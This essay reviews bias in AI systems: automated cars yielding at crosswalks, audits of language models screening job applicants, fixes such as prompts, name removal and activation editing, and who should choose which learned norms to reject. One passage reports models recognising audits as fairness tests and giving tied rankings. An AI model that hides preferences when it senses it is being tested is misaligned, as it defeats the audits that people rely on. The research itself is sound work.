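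Researchers found that drivers in Portland stopped past the stop line more often for Black pedestrians. An automated car that did the same would still pass both tests as long as the safety driver felt no need to brake.

A regulator could run a better test by repeating the Portland experiment with automated cars and more pedestrians of each race. Researchers would record whether the car stopped, when it began to brake and how much space it left. They should also log when the car first detected each person. If it braked late for Black pedestrians because its cameras detected them late, better demonstrations of yielding would not solve the problem.

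## Audits and repairs of language models that screen job applicants

Researchers can test software that screens job applications for bias by sending it the same application repeatedly and changing only the name. They have done this with dozens of language models, and the direction of any bias varies much more than it does among human employers.

### Amazon's abandoned tool

The best-known biased screening tool is older than today's language models. Dastin's Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) describes software that Amazon began building in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The developers trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The software marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favoured verbs such as "executed"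 and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

Amazon edited the software to treat the known terms neutrally. But the models had learned to recognise about 50,000 terms, and nobody could rule out that others were having the same effect. By early 2017 the company had disbanded the team, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The account comes from five anonymous sources and doesn't include how many stars a woman typically lost.

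Employers can now screen applicants with a general-purpose language model instead of a system trained on one company's files. Such a model has learned from a huge range of text and often from raters' choices. Automated screening already carries legal risk. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all of the largest American companies use, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

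### Fourteen models, 24,024 pairs each

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a correspondence audit on fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They invented four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. They showed each model one candidate at a time and asked for a yes-or-no decision on whether to offer a phone interview. A second set of pairs compared men with women.

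The table gives the callback gaps for five of the models, in percentage points. Positive numbers favour White names or men.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (could be chance) | 0.11 (could be chance) |

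GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that favoured White names. Its gap was about the same as the 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues measured among large American employers, in the field experiment that this audit used as its template. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are weak enough that they could be due to chance, given that the study tested fourteen models.

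An employer who looked only at these averages would not see how often a name changed the decision in either direction. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it chose the White name 953 times and the Black name 443 times, a difference of 510, or 2.12% of all pairs. The largest gap in favour of Black names, 3.01 points, came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. It gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, and about 60% of these favoured the Black name. Llama favoured one group less consistently than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but changing the name altered its answer far more often.

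### What could explain the reversal

Gao and colleagues suggest that the cause is post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training. They propose that GPT-3.5-turbo still reproduced pro-White patterns in its training text, that later tuning pushed models past neutrality, and that the newest tuning has brought some of those patterns back. The gaps for OpenAI's models are consistent with this explanation, at 2.12, −0.61 and −0.14 in order of release. The racial and gender gaps also tend to move together across models, as one would expect if a single process affected both.

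This is plausible, but the audit can't establish it because it includes only one old model. Companies could also change the training text, model size and tuning all at once between generations, and the audit records only the final answers. Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Llama-3.3-70B came out four months apart in 2024 with gaps of −3.01 and −0.16, so the release date can't be the whole explanation.

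Other studies contradict the idea that gender bias simply switched direction in 2024. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models, mostly from 2023, and found that women were already 14% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study, JobFair, in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in all three industries tested. Versions of GPT-3.5 have therefore favoured men in one audit and women in another.

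The choice of names could also affect the results. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which found the lowest scores for White men's names, reports that human raters found those names harder to pronounce than almost any other group's. A model that preferred names only because they were easy to pronounce would appear to favour Black or female applicants. This can't fully explain the reversal, though, because Gao and colleagues drew names from the same lists for every model.

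Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that three leading models favoured Black and female applicants when the prompt included Meta's description of its company culture, which praises diversity. To test whether this praise explained the preference, they deleted every phrase about diversity, and the gaps stayed about the same size.

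A developer could isolate the effect of tuning by tuning several copies of one untuned model on different data and running the same audit on each. Without such an experiment, nobody can tell whether raters' choices, written guidelines or something else changed the later models' behavior.

### Gender in a Japanese setting

If the newer models' preference for women came from American or European norms, it might disappear elsewhere. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested this in Japan, where women hold only about 11% of managerial positions. They took 60 real résumés from finance and healthcare and had Claude convert them into the standard Japanese format, the *rirekisho*. They put each résumé under twelve male and twelve female first names, always with the surname Sato, and submitted each version for both a senior and a junior job. Five models scored every combination under three conditions, for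 a total of 43,200 calls.

Female names raised the overall score by 0.162 points on a scale from 1 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.121 to 0.203). The effect was largest in GPT-4o, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was smaller in DeepSeek-V3, and there was no clear effect in Llama 3.3 70B. The effect was similar in both industries and for all four jobs, which included nurse and finance manager.

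The models also scored women 0.141 points higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, so they were not simply copying the habits of Japanese employers. But the careers in these résumés were still American, which makes the cultural scores hard to interpret.

A single model can favour different groups depending on the question. Gerszberg and colleagues asked each model how qualified a candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay. Most models rated women as more qualified but offered them lower pay, although the pay gap averaged under 3 cents on the dollar across industries. An audit limited to hiring decisions would have missed this contrast.

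### How the design of an audit affects the result

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, examined the effect of the question's format more systematically. In an earlier study of charitable aid, models had favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. To test whether this also happens in hiring, lending and emergency medicine, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, asking each to rate applications from 1 to 5, accept or reject them, or rank them in groups of four.

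The reversal did not recur. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, a Black name raised the rating by 0.047 points, and callback rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points. In the rankings, being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest difference between groups. The data are too imprecise to show that position matters more than group, but it matters about as much.

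A null result is informative only if the audit could have detected a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted artificial disparities in some of the rankings. Their analysis measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less. A larger follow-up on hiring ruled out a ranking penalty of more than 0.052 places for Black names. For lending and medicine, the data do not rule out larger penalties.

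Models can also recognise an audit. When four applications were identical except for names that signalled different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. The ties may have been a response to nearly identical text rather than an attempt to hide a preference, since the models also tied every time when the applications differed only in a detail such as a hobby. To get informative rankings, the researchers mixed applicants of different quality, and the models then volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time.

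An audit can produce a false gap even when the model has no quirk. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the subset they used happened to pair Black names with weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference was 0.01.

Other teams have found strong effects of format. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, asked four models to choose the better of two résumés. All four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two of them picked the weaker one more often than the stronger one when the weaker came second. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the first candidate had the advantage, so employers can't correct for position with one fixed adjustment. They could instead show each pair in both orders and average the results.

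Roy and colleagues found that Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes had no significant overall effect on scores, but some individual scores diverged widely. For one IT job, GPT-OSS-120B scored the same résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked such examples after seeing the results, and in others the difference ran in the opposite direction, so the examples are better evidence of unstable scoring than of bias against one caste.

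Whether an audit allows ties can matter even more. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine models pairs of equally qualified Australian applicants with different ethnic backgrounds. When the models had to pick one applicant, those from other groups won 0.39 times as often as Anglo applicants, or about 28 of every 100 pairs. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so for at least 94% of pairs, and the disparity disappeared.

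Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious. That seems right if the aim is to learn whether a model rates one applicant higher than another. But an employer with one interview left also has to choose. If its software breaks ties in favour of Anglo applicants, other applicants lose interviews, however weak the preference. An audit should therefore use the same format as the employer.

### Telling the model to be fair

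The easiest repair to try is adding an instruction to the prompt. In the second condition of the Japanese experiment, the prompt included an instruction to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The advantage for female names was still 0.137 points, compared with 0.162 without the instruction. In the main statistical analysis, the estimated reduction was 0.023 points, which could easily be chance. With the instruction, all five models significantly favoured women, including Llama, which had not clearly done so without it. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording and did not measure whether it made the scores less accurate.

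Karvonen and Marks tried four wordings of an instruction not to discriminate, from a brief legal reminder to a long statement of principles. They used 111 real résumés from information technology and changed the names to signal race and gender. In simple prompts with these instructions, racial gaps in interview rates stayed below about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added realistic details such as the company's name, location and culture. With the same instructions, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. Across the models and settings they tested, average gaps reached 12 points.

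Asking the models to explain their decisions was no more dependable. In the Meta setting, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini stopped favouring Black applicants when prompted to explain each decision, but the bias returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In a related test of Claude 4 Sonnet, changing the name and pronouns reversed the decision on 63 résumés, yet the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, the model judged a military career good enough for an interview when the applicant was named Tamika Williams, but judged the same career too far from modern technology work when the name was Todd Baker. A manager who read only one of these explanations would probably find it reasonable.

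Gerszberg and colleagues similarly found that neither asking for reasons nor including a statement about diversity and fairness consistently removed gender bias. Asking for reasons also made the models 15–40% less likely to hire anyone, so a company that did this to be fairer might unintentionally reject many more applicants. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested 18 models on résumés for jobs in Singapore. Asking for reasons narrowed the gap between groups in some models and widened it in others, and on average the gap grew slightly.

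### Removing names

In the third condition of the Japanese experiment, a program replaced every name with a neutral label before the model saw the résumé. In the analysis of this condition, a visible female name added 0.139 points to the score, and hiding the name removed 0.135 of those points. Hiding names otherwise barely changed the average score, so there was no sign of a general loss, although the experiment had no independent measure of each candidate's quality.

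The near-total success follows partly from the design. The male and female versions of each résumé differed only in the name, so without it they were identical, and any remaining difference in scores had to be noise. About 17% of these identical pairs still received different scores. The experiment shows that the models had been responding to the name. But real applications from men and women differ in other ways too, and a real *rirekisho* includes a photograph, so the experiment can't show that hiding names works on them.

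GPT-4o also unexpectedly refused 42% of the requests with hidden names, apparently because the label used to hide them triggered its safety filter, so the researchers had to leave the model out of this comparison. A company could probably avoid this with a different label, but it would need to check for refusals before relying on the system.

### How other details reveal the group

Tan and colleagues studied what remains after names are gone. They wrote a neutral résumé for each of 100 job advertisements and created versions with languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men and women in Singapore. A Malay applicant might volunteer at a mosque, for example, and a male applicant might build computers as a hobby. The models identified ethnicity almost perfectly. Gender was nearly as easy, but it took several clues together:

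| Details left in the résumé | Accuracy score for gender (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Languages only | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.98 |

These details also affected the results. When models scored each résumé separately, those of Chinese men did best on average and those of Malay women worst. Men did better than women in all four ethnic groups, whereas the Japanese study found a preference for women. A hobby such as building computers may look relevant to some jobs, which could explain part of the advantage for men, but the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. When only the stated language differed, all four models tested chose the Chinese version most often, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

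In Singapore, languages alone were enough to reveal an applicant's ethnicity, but deleting them from résumés would not reliably hide it. Chen and Xiao listed English as the only language on all 620 of their résumés and varied only the descriptions of community work and interests. The models still identified the applicant's background 76% of the time. They were right every time when the clues were explicit, and between 9% and 69% of the time, depending on the model, when the clues were subtle.

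A model that can infer an applicant's group won't necessarily discriminate against that group. When Chen and Xiao's models scored applicants individually, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100. Tan and colleagues found larger disparities partly because they counted how often a group achieved the top score for a job, and losing one point can be enough to miss it. Whether a one-point loss matters depends on how many applicants an employer interviews and how close their scores are.

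A chatbot can even add clues that the applicant never supplied. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen write German résumés from 30 anonymous profiles, each paired with 40 different names. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles, for example by changing *Beraterin* (female consultant) to *Berater*. A simple statistical model could still tell from the remaining words whether a résumé had been written for a man or a woman, because the chatbots chose slightly different neutral words for each. The model could barely tell whether the deleted name had been German or Turkish. Amazon's developers had the same problem with the words "executed" and "captured", which a name filter would not catch.

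### Editing the representation of race and gender

Karvonen and Marks proposed changing how the model processes an application rather than changing the application itself. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer of its network. They ran the model on invented scenarios about White and Black people and averaged the activations for each group. Subtracting one average from the other, with some rescaling, gives a direction u that roughly corresponds to race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

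They then moved all activations to the midpoint between the groups along each direction. For one direction, the formula is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v is the original activation, v·u is its position along the direction, and b is the midpoint. If text about White people averages 3 on this scale and text about Black people averages −1, the midpoint is 1. An activation at 2.5 moves to 1, and so does one at −2, while everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. The researchers did this at every word and every layer while the model was reading the résumé.

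In the realistic settings where instructions had failed, the edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also reduced bias when a college affiliation was the only clue to race. The models had favoured applicants associated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those associated with Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had not used colleges to find the directions, so the reduction suggests that the models had inferred race from the college.

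The table gives the cost for the four models they edited, in percentage points. MMLU is a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Change in MMLU score | Change in interview rate, simple prompts | Change in interview rate, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 | −1.4 | −6.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.1 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.7 | −0.7 | +13.5 |

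The edit made Gemma-3 12B more lenient towards everyone, as well as correcting bias. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to the correction of bias. But if two equally large groups have interview rates 12 points apart, raising the lower rate to match the higher one increases the average by only 6 points, and Gemma's average rose by 13.5. An employer could compensate with a stricter threshold, but would first have to notice the change, and MMLU scores wouldn't show it. The study didn't test whether the edited models chose better employees.

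Other research supports the idea that such directions influence decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports that shifting a model's activations along a racial direction could turn approvals into denials, while directions calculated from two sets of names of the same race had much less effect. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which includes a hiring task, reports that tests of a model's answers often understate how much its activations distinguish between groups. A model that passes an audit may therefore still contain a distinction that could affect its answers to a different prompt, as happened when Karvonen and Marks added company details.

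But editing can also backfire. When *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) removed the gender direction from only five layers of models that recommend books and films, the recommendations for different genders diverged more than before. Karvonen and Marks instead moved activations to the midpoint in every layer. They had also tried deleting the directions, but the Gemma-3 models could then no longer give valid answers. The results depend on the details of the method, so an employer would have to repeat the audit after every edit.

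Most employers can't make such an edit themselves, because it requires access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers. The developer also has to choose the groups in advance. Karvonen and Marks built their directions by comparing Black people with White people and men with women, and nobody has shown that the same edit would help a Malay applicant in Singapore.

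## Who decides which learned norms to reject

Before Karvonen and Marks could edit a language model, they had to decide that race and gender should not affect who gets an interview, and no data could have told them so. A developer at the crosswalk would face the same decision even after solving every problem of inference. Suppose that films and interviews prove that drivers stop less often for group B because they dislike people from B. The developer now knows the drivers' true reward function, and a car that maximises it drives past everyone from B. A perfectly inferred prejudice is still a prejudice. (Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns an earlier step, the assumptions we need to find out what the drivers want at all.)

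Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, illustrate the gap between what people do and what is ethical with an invalid argument: few people are honest, therefore dishonesty is ethical. The argument is invalid because its conclusion contains a moral judgment and its premise doesn't. Philosophers call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy. A developer could repair the logic by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences, but that premise is hard to accept because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery.

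Developers often apply a moral standard without saying so. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. They suggest that the same method, used on a crowded New York street, could have produced a "demon wheelchair" that jostled everyone. The designers got a polite wheelchair because they chose polite pedestrians for it to learn from. Gabriel (2020) asks in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* who should make such choices, and whether the data should leave out people who behave in clearly unethical ways.

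### What people would choose on reflection

One answer is to let the demonstrators judge themselves. Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, point out that developers often train an algorithm to predict behaviour when they want to know a mental state behind it, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion. They call this an inversion problem. Inferring preferences from clicks requires psychology, just as calculating distance from the return time of a sonar echo requires physics to account for how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water.

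Their main example is a smart pantry that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and so keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the Doritos always disappear and orders bigger bags. More data would improve its predictions of what the owner eats but wouldn't correct its mistake about what the owner wants.

On this view, people stereotype more when they act automatically, so a machine should learn what they would choose with more thought. The advantage over other standards is that nobody imposes a foreign morality on the demonstrators. If drivers would be ashamed to learn that they stop less often for people from B, a car that stops equally often for everyone serves them better than one that copies their behavior.

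How far this works depends on whether developers have something to check the behaviour against. The rule book defines baseball's strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires call strikes in an irregular oval. A developer who trained a robot umpire on their calls could correct it using the rule book. Kleinberg et al. also cite evidence that clinicians more often miss physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients. In that case, developers can train on the pain patients report instead. But developers have no rule book for what a driver wants. Like Agan and colleagues, Kleinberg et al. treat the more deliberate choice as the preference.

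The larger difficulty is that people can be prejudiced even after careful thought. If a bias would survive full deliberation, this method would have the system treat that bias as a genuine preference and act on it. Gabriel makes the general point with David Hume's view that a person can be fully informed and reason well while pursuing any goal, including harming others. In Bohren and colleagues' experiment, employers who learned each group's true average had not been acting in haste, but they seemed to discriminate more against women.

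Asking the victims might not help either. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may become reconciled to deprivation. Pedestrians from B who have waited at kerbs all their lives might honestly report that they don't mind.

Slower thinking still has some value. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) cites research in which it often reduced unethical behaviour, but also studies in which professional ethicists' moral judgments were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant details as other people's. Reflection is a good way to find prejudices that people would reject once they noticed them, but it doesn't help with prejudices they would defend.

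### What the community already does

Oliveira and colleagues, who trained machines on the onion-sharing game, want AI systems to learn values as children do, from the people around them. They object to systems trained on text from the whole internet because these apply one set of values everywhere, though cultures may differ in what they accept. They note that the people who build AI often find other cultures' values hard to appreciate. A machine that keeps learning could also change with its community, while a rule fixed today might stay in place after the people who believed in it are gone.

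Gabriel's worry about domination strengthens this case. People hold different but reasonable beliefs about how to live, and even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone. Building that theory into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who don't accept it.

A community's norms include its injustices. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that their method could pick up stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination where these are common, just as children acquire racial biases from observing adults. They suggest filtering what the machine learns and does, to block conduct that is discriminatory or breaks the society's laws or principles. These filters would work in a city where the law requires equal treatment and drivers ignore it, but a filter based on the law would allow segregation in a society whose laws require it. Gabriel argues that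 governing a territory does not give anyone the right to determine how AI is used there, and that oppressive practices may justify constraints even when most people support those practices.

It is also unclear whose behaviour represents the community. At the crosswalk, all the demonstrations come from drivers, so a machine that learns from them never learns what the pedestrians, who belong to the same community, think of the custom.

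Kim, Donaldson and Hooker raise a similar problem about the Moral Machine, a website that collected over 30 million responses, from more than 180 countries, to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Researchers used the responses to estimate how much people in each region valued, for example, saving a young person rather than an old one. If a region valued members of a minority less, cars built on its answers would give those people's lives less weight. The dilemmas didn't mention race or ethnicity, but Kim and colleagues argue that leaving these out was itself an ethical choice. It hides a bias that the culture may have, and it leaves the region's other preferences unexamined.

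One proposal gives local custom a smaller role. In some places, drivers on a main road expect cars to pull out from side streets without waiting for a gap, and make room for them. Elsewhere drivers don't expect this, and pulling out is dangerous. A developer needs to know the local custom only because it affects what is safe, and the reason to follow it is to protect people on the road.

This explains why a machine should drive on the right in most of Europe and on the left in Australia. It doesn't reliably exclude unjust customs, though, because people come to rely on those too. If local drivers never expect the car ahead to stop for someone from B, stopping may cause a rear-end collision. A developer who considered only immediate safety might program the car not to stop, which would help preserve the custom.

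### Principles written in advance

If neither reflection nor custom reliably excludes injustice, a developer could start with principles. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) criticise the idea that inverse reinforcement learning can guarantee ethical AI in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*. They want a hybrid system that learns but also represents norms explicitly, which they consider necessary for basic coordination and moral reasoning between people and machines.

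The same researchers later tested one advantage of explicit norms. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018), a simulated robot should care for a patient from when the patient consents until the patient withdraws consent. The patient signals only occasionally, and between signals the robot's description of the current situation doesn't include the last one. In each of 500 trials, an IRL algorithm learned from correct behaviour, but its policy was wrong in 30–70% of time steps because a reward based only on the current situation can't depend on earlier consent. A single logical formula expresses the norm exactly. A designer could solve the problem for IRL by adding the last signal to the description, but would have to know beforehand that it mattered.

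People can also read an explicit norm and object to it. But Kasenberg and colleagues infer their norms from behaviour, so the same method applied to our drivers might produce the rule "do not stop for anyone from B". The developer would notice that rule more easily than a negative number in a reward function, but would still need a reason to reject it.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson try to supply such reasons. They derive principles from the idea that if my reasons justify an action for me, they must justify it for anyone in the same position. Their generalization principle forbids an action if my reasons for it could not still hold if everyone with those reasons did the same. Suppose I steal a watch because I want one and can get away with it. If everyone in that position stole, shops would improve their security and I could no longer get away with it, so the principle forbids the theft. A second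 principle requires respect for other people's ethical plans. A third requires choosing, among the actions still allowed, the one that can rationally be expected to do the most good overall. Each principle yields a "test proposition" about the world, which we can check by observation. For example, a survey of shop owners could show how they would respond to widespread theft.

The crosswalk is a hard case for this scheme. Suppose a driver plans to save time by not stopping for people from B. Every driver could follow that plan and still save time, so it seems to pass the generalization test. It may also pass the second test if pedestrians plan to cross only when no car is coming. The remaining test is the overall good. If stopping saves a pedestrian 3 units of trouble and causes the driver 2, the driver should stop for both groups. But if the driver's dislike of helping people from B counts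 as another 2 units, stopping for them causes the driver 4 units of trouble, and under this test the driver should not stop. Applying the test therefore requires somebody to decide whether such a feeling counts.

Kim and colleagues don't claim that their three principles are complete, and they leave defending them to other work. A developer could add a fourth, that a car must not treat pedestrians differently because of their group. This principle would be easy to apply at the crosswalk, and I think most readers would agree that it is right, but it would still be the developer's choice.

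Kim and colleagues ask what a machine in a hybrid system may still learn from people once a developer has fixed some principles. If it learns other ethical norms, those norms may also be unjust. For example, a car with a fixed rule of equal treatment could still learn from local drivers how long to wait for a slow pedestrian, and those drivers might be impatient with everyone.

### Three measures of equal treatment

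Principles also need interpretation. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found global agreement on a few principles, including justice and fairness, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. Some people apply fairness only to how a system makes decisions, while others also apply it to who benefits. For software that screens job applicants, three common measures make the disagreement precise:

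- Demographic parity requires that the same share of each group get a favourable decision, such as an interview.
- Equal opportunity requires that the same share of each group's qualified applicants get one.
- Calibration requires that a score mean the same for each group. Of the applicants who score 80%, about 80% in each group should turn out to be qualified.

The measures can conflict when groups differ in their base rates, the share of each group that is qualified. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 in A and 35 in B are qualified. The software gives everyone a score of either 80% or 20%. In group A, 40 of the 50 people who score 80% are qualified, as are 10 of the 50 who score 20%. In group B, 20 of the 25 people who score 80% are qualified, as are 15 of the 75 who score 20%. The scores are perfectly calibrated because, in both groups, each score equals the share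 of people with that score who are qualified.

The first row of the table shows the results when an employer interviews only high scorers. In the other two rows, the employer adds randomly chosen low scorers from B until the interviews satisfy the measure named in that row.

| Rule | Interviews, A and B | Qualified applicants interviewed, A and B | Interviewees who are qualified, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
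| Same cut-off for everyone | 50 and 25 | 80% and 57% | 80% and 80% |
| Demographic parity | 50 and 50 | 80% and 71% | 80% and 50% |
| Equal opportunity | 50 and 65 | 80% and 80% | 80% and 43% |

In this example, parity and equal opportunity happen to agree if the employer instead interviews about 42% of each group. But the employer would then reject some people from A who scored 80% and interview some from B who scored 20%. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-offs by race on employment tests.

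Better software would remove only part of the conflict. If it identified qualified applicants without error, the employer could interview exactly those people, which would satisfy equal opportunity and calibration. But the employer would then interview 50 people from A and 35 from B, so demographic parity would still fail. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that if the software is imperfect and the base rates differ, no calibrated score can give both groups the same average score among qualified people and the same average among unqualified people. In the example, qualified applicants from A score 68% on average and those from B 54%.

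The choice between the measures depends partly on why the base rates differ. If people from B had worse schools, demographic parity stops the employer from passing on that disadvantage, but some of those interviewed may not be able to do the job. If the records are wrong because supervisors underrate people from B, equal opportunity and calibration both rest on a biased definition of "qualified". Calibrated predictions can also reflect prejudice. Software that predicts a 60% chance that drivers will stop for people from A and a 40% chance for people from B is perfectly calibrated to the drivers at the crosswalk, but its accuracy doesn't justify driving as they do.

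### Letting people agree or vote

Since reasonable people will disagree about principles and measures, Gabriel looks for a fair way to choose rather than a correct moral theory. The choice could be based on what people already agree on for different reasons, such as human rights. Some support these rights because they think life is sacred, others because rights have worked well in practice. Agreement is widest on duties not to harm people, which cover few situations, and weaker on duties to provide them with goods. Such agreement would give an employer little help in choosing between demographic parity and equal opportunity.

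Another possibility comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. If groups A and B are equally large and traffic allows a car to stop for only half of all pedestrians, it could stop for 50% of each group, or for 60% of A and 40% of B. Someone behind the veil has a 50% chance of getting a car to stop under either policy. A person who cared only about that average would have no reason to prefer equal treatment, while one who wanted to protect the worse-off group would choose it. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. That is plausible, but these people are hypothetical, so someone still has to judge what they would choose.

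Real people could vote on which learned norms to reject. In a post about Gabriel's paper, Google DeepMind (2020) called democratic methods such as voting and broad deliberation "more promising still" than the alternatives. Voting gives everyone an equal say, and the result has a legitimacy that a company's private decision lacks. European governments are already using a procedure of this kind to decide whether Tesla's cars may exceed speed limits as human drivers do.

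Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision, shows that votes don't always produce a clear answer. Suppose three equally large blocs of voters rank the rules in the table:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parity | Equal opportunity | Same cut-off |
| 2 | Equal opportunity | Same cut-off | Parity |
| 3 | Same cut-off | Parity | Equal opportunity |

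Two-thirds of voters prefer parity to equal opportunity, two-thirds prefer equal opportunity to the same cut-off, and two-thirds prefer the same cut-off to parity. Whichever rule wins, most voters prefer one of the others. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options always satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions.

A clear majority can be worse than a voting cycle because it can keep an unjust custom in place. If 80% of a city's voters belong to group A and most of them like the present custom at the crosswalk, a fair vote will keep it. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker doubt that any method of adding up preferences can avoid the naturalistic fallacy, because the total is still a fact about what people prefer. Requiring a larger majority for any change would not protect members of group B, because it would make an existing injustice harder to remove.

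The usual protection is to prevent an ordinary vote from overriding some rights. Gabriel discusses a proposal to give AI a "constitution" whose basic rules need stronger endorsement than everyday ones. Equal treatment at crosswalks could be a basic rule, while cities could vote on customs such as letting the first oncoming car turn left. But people have to write the constitution and decide which customs it covers, and they may share the prejudices of their time. Gabriel therefore warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality. So people from B need a way to challenge a crosswalk norm after the cars have learned it, even if the vote that approved it was fair.

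## Methods that correct unfair demonstrations during learning

A developer who has decided that drivers treat group B unjustly must keep the car from learning to do the same. Finding better drivers to learn from may be impossible if most drivers treat group B this way, so researchers have tried to change the learning procedure instead. The simplest method is a fairness constraint, which limits how differently the trained system may treat the groups.

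### An equal-rates constraint at the crosswalk

Drivers at the crosswalk yield to 60% of pedestrians from group A and 40% from group B. Suppose the developer trains a policy to copy them but requires it to yield to both groups at the same rate. If the groups are equally common, the rate that best fits the data is 50%. The average training loss rises only from 0.67 to 0.69, so the constraint barely worsens the fit. But the policy yields to people from group A less often than the drivers did.

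The same constraint has more erratic effects on a reward function. If the reward for yielding must be the same for both groups, it depends on how many pedestrians belong to each:

| Pedestrians from A | Drivers' overall yielding rate | Learned reward for yielding | What a reward-maximising machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56% | 0.24 | Stops for everyone |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | Is indifferent |
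| 20% | 44% | −0.24 | Stops for no one |

All three machines treat the groups equally, but the last one does so by driving past everybody. The developer therefore also has to choose which treatment all groups receive, as with the names in BA-DPO.

The developer could instead take the drivers' treatment of group A as the standard and ignore how they treated B. The inferred reward for yielding is then 0.41 for everyone, and the car always stops. This works only if the distortion is limited to the data about B.

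### Recovering the right decisions from biased labels

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) make that assumption about records of decisions such as hiring and lending. They ask when a fairness constraint would lead a program learning from prejudiced records to the most accurate rule.

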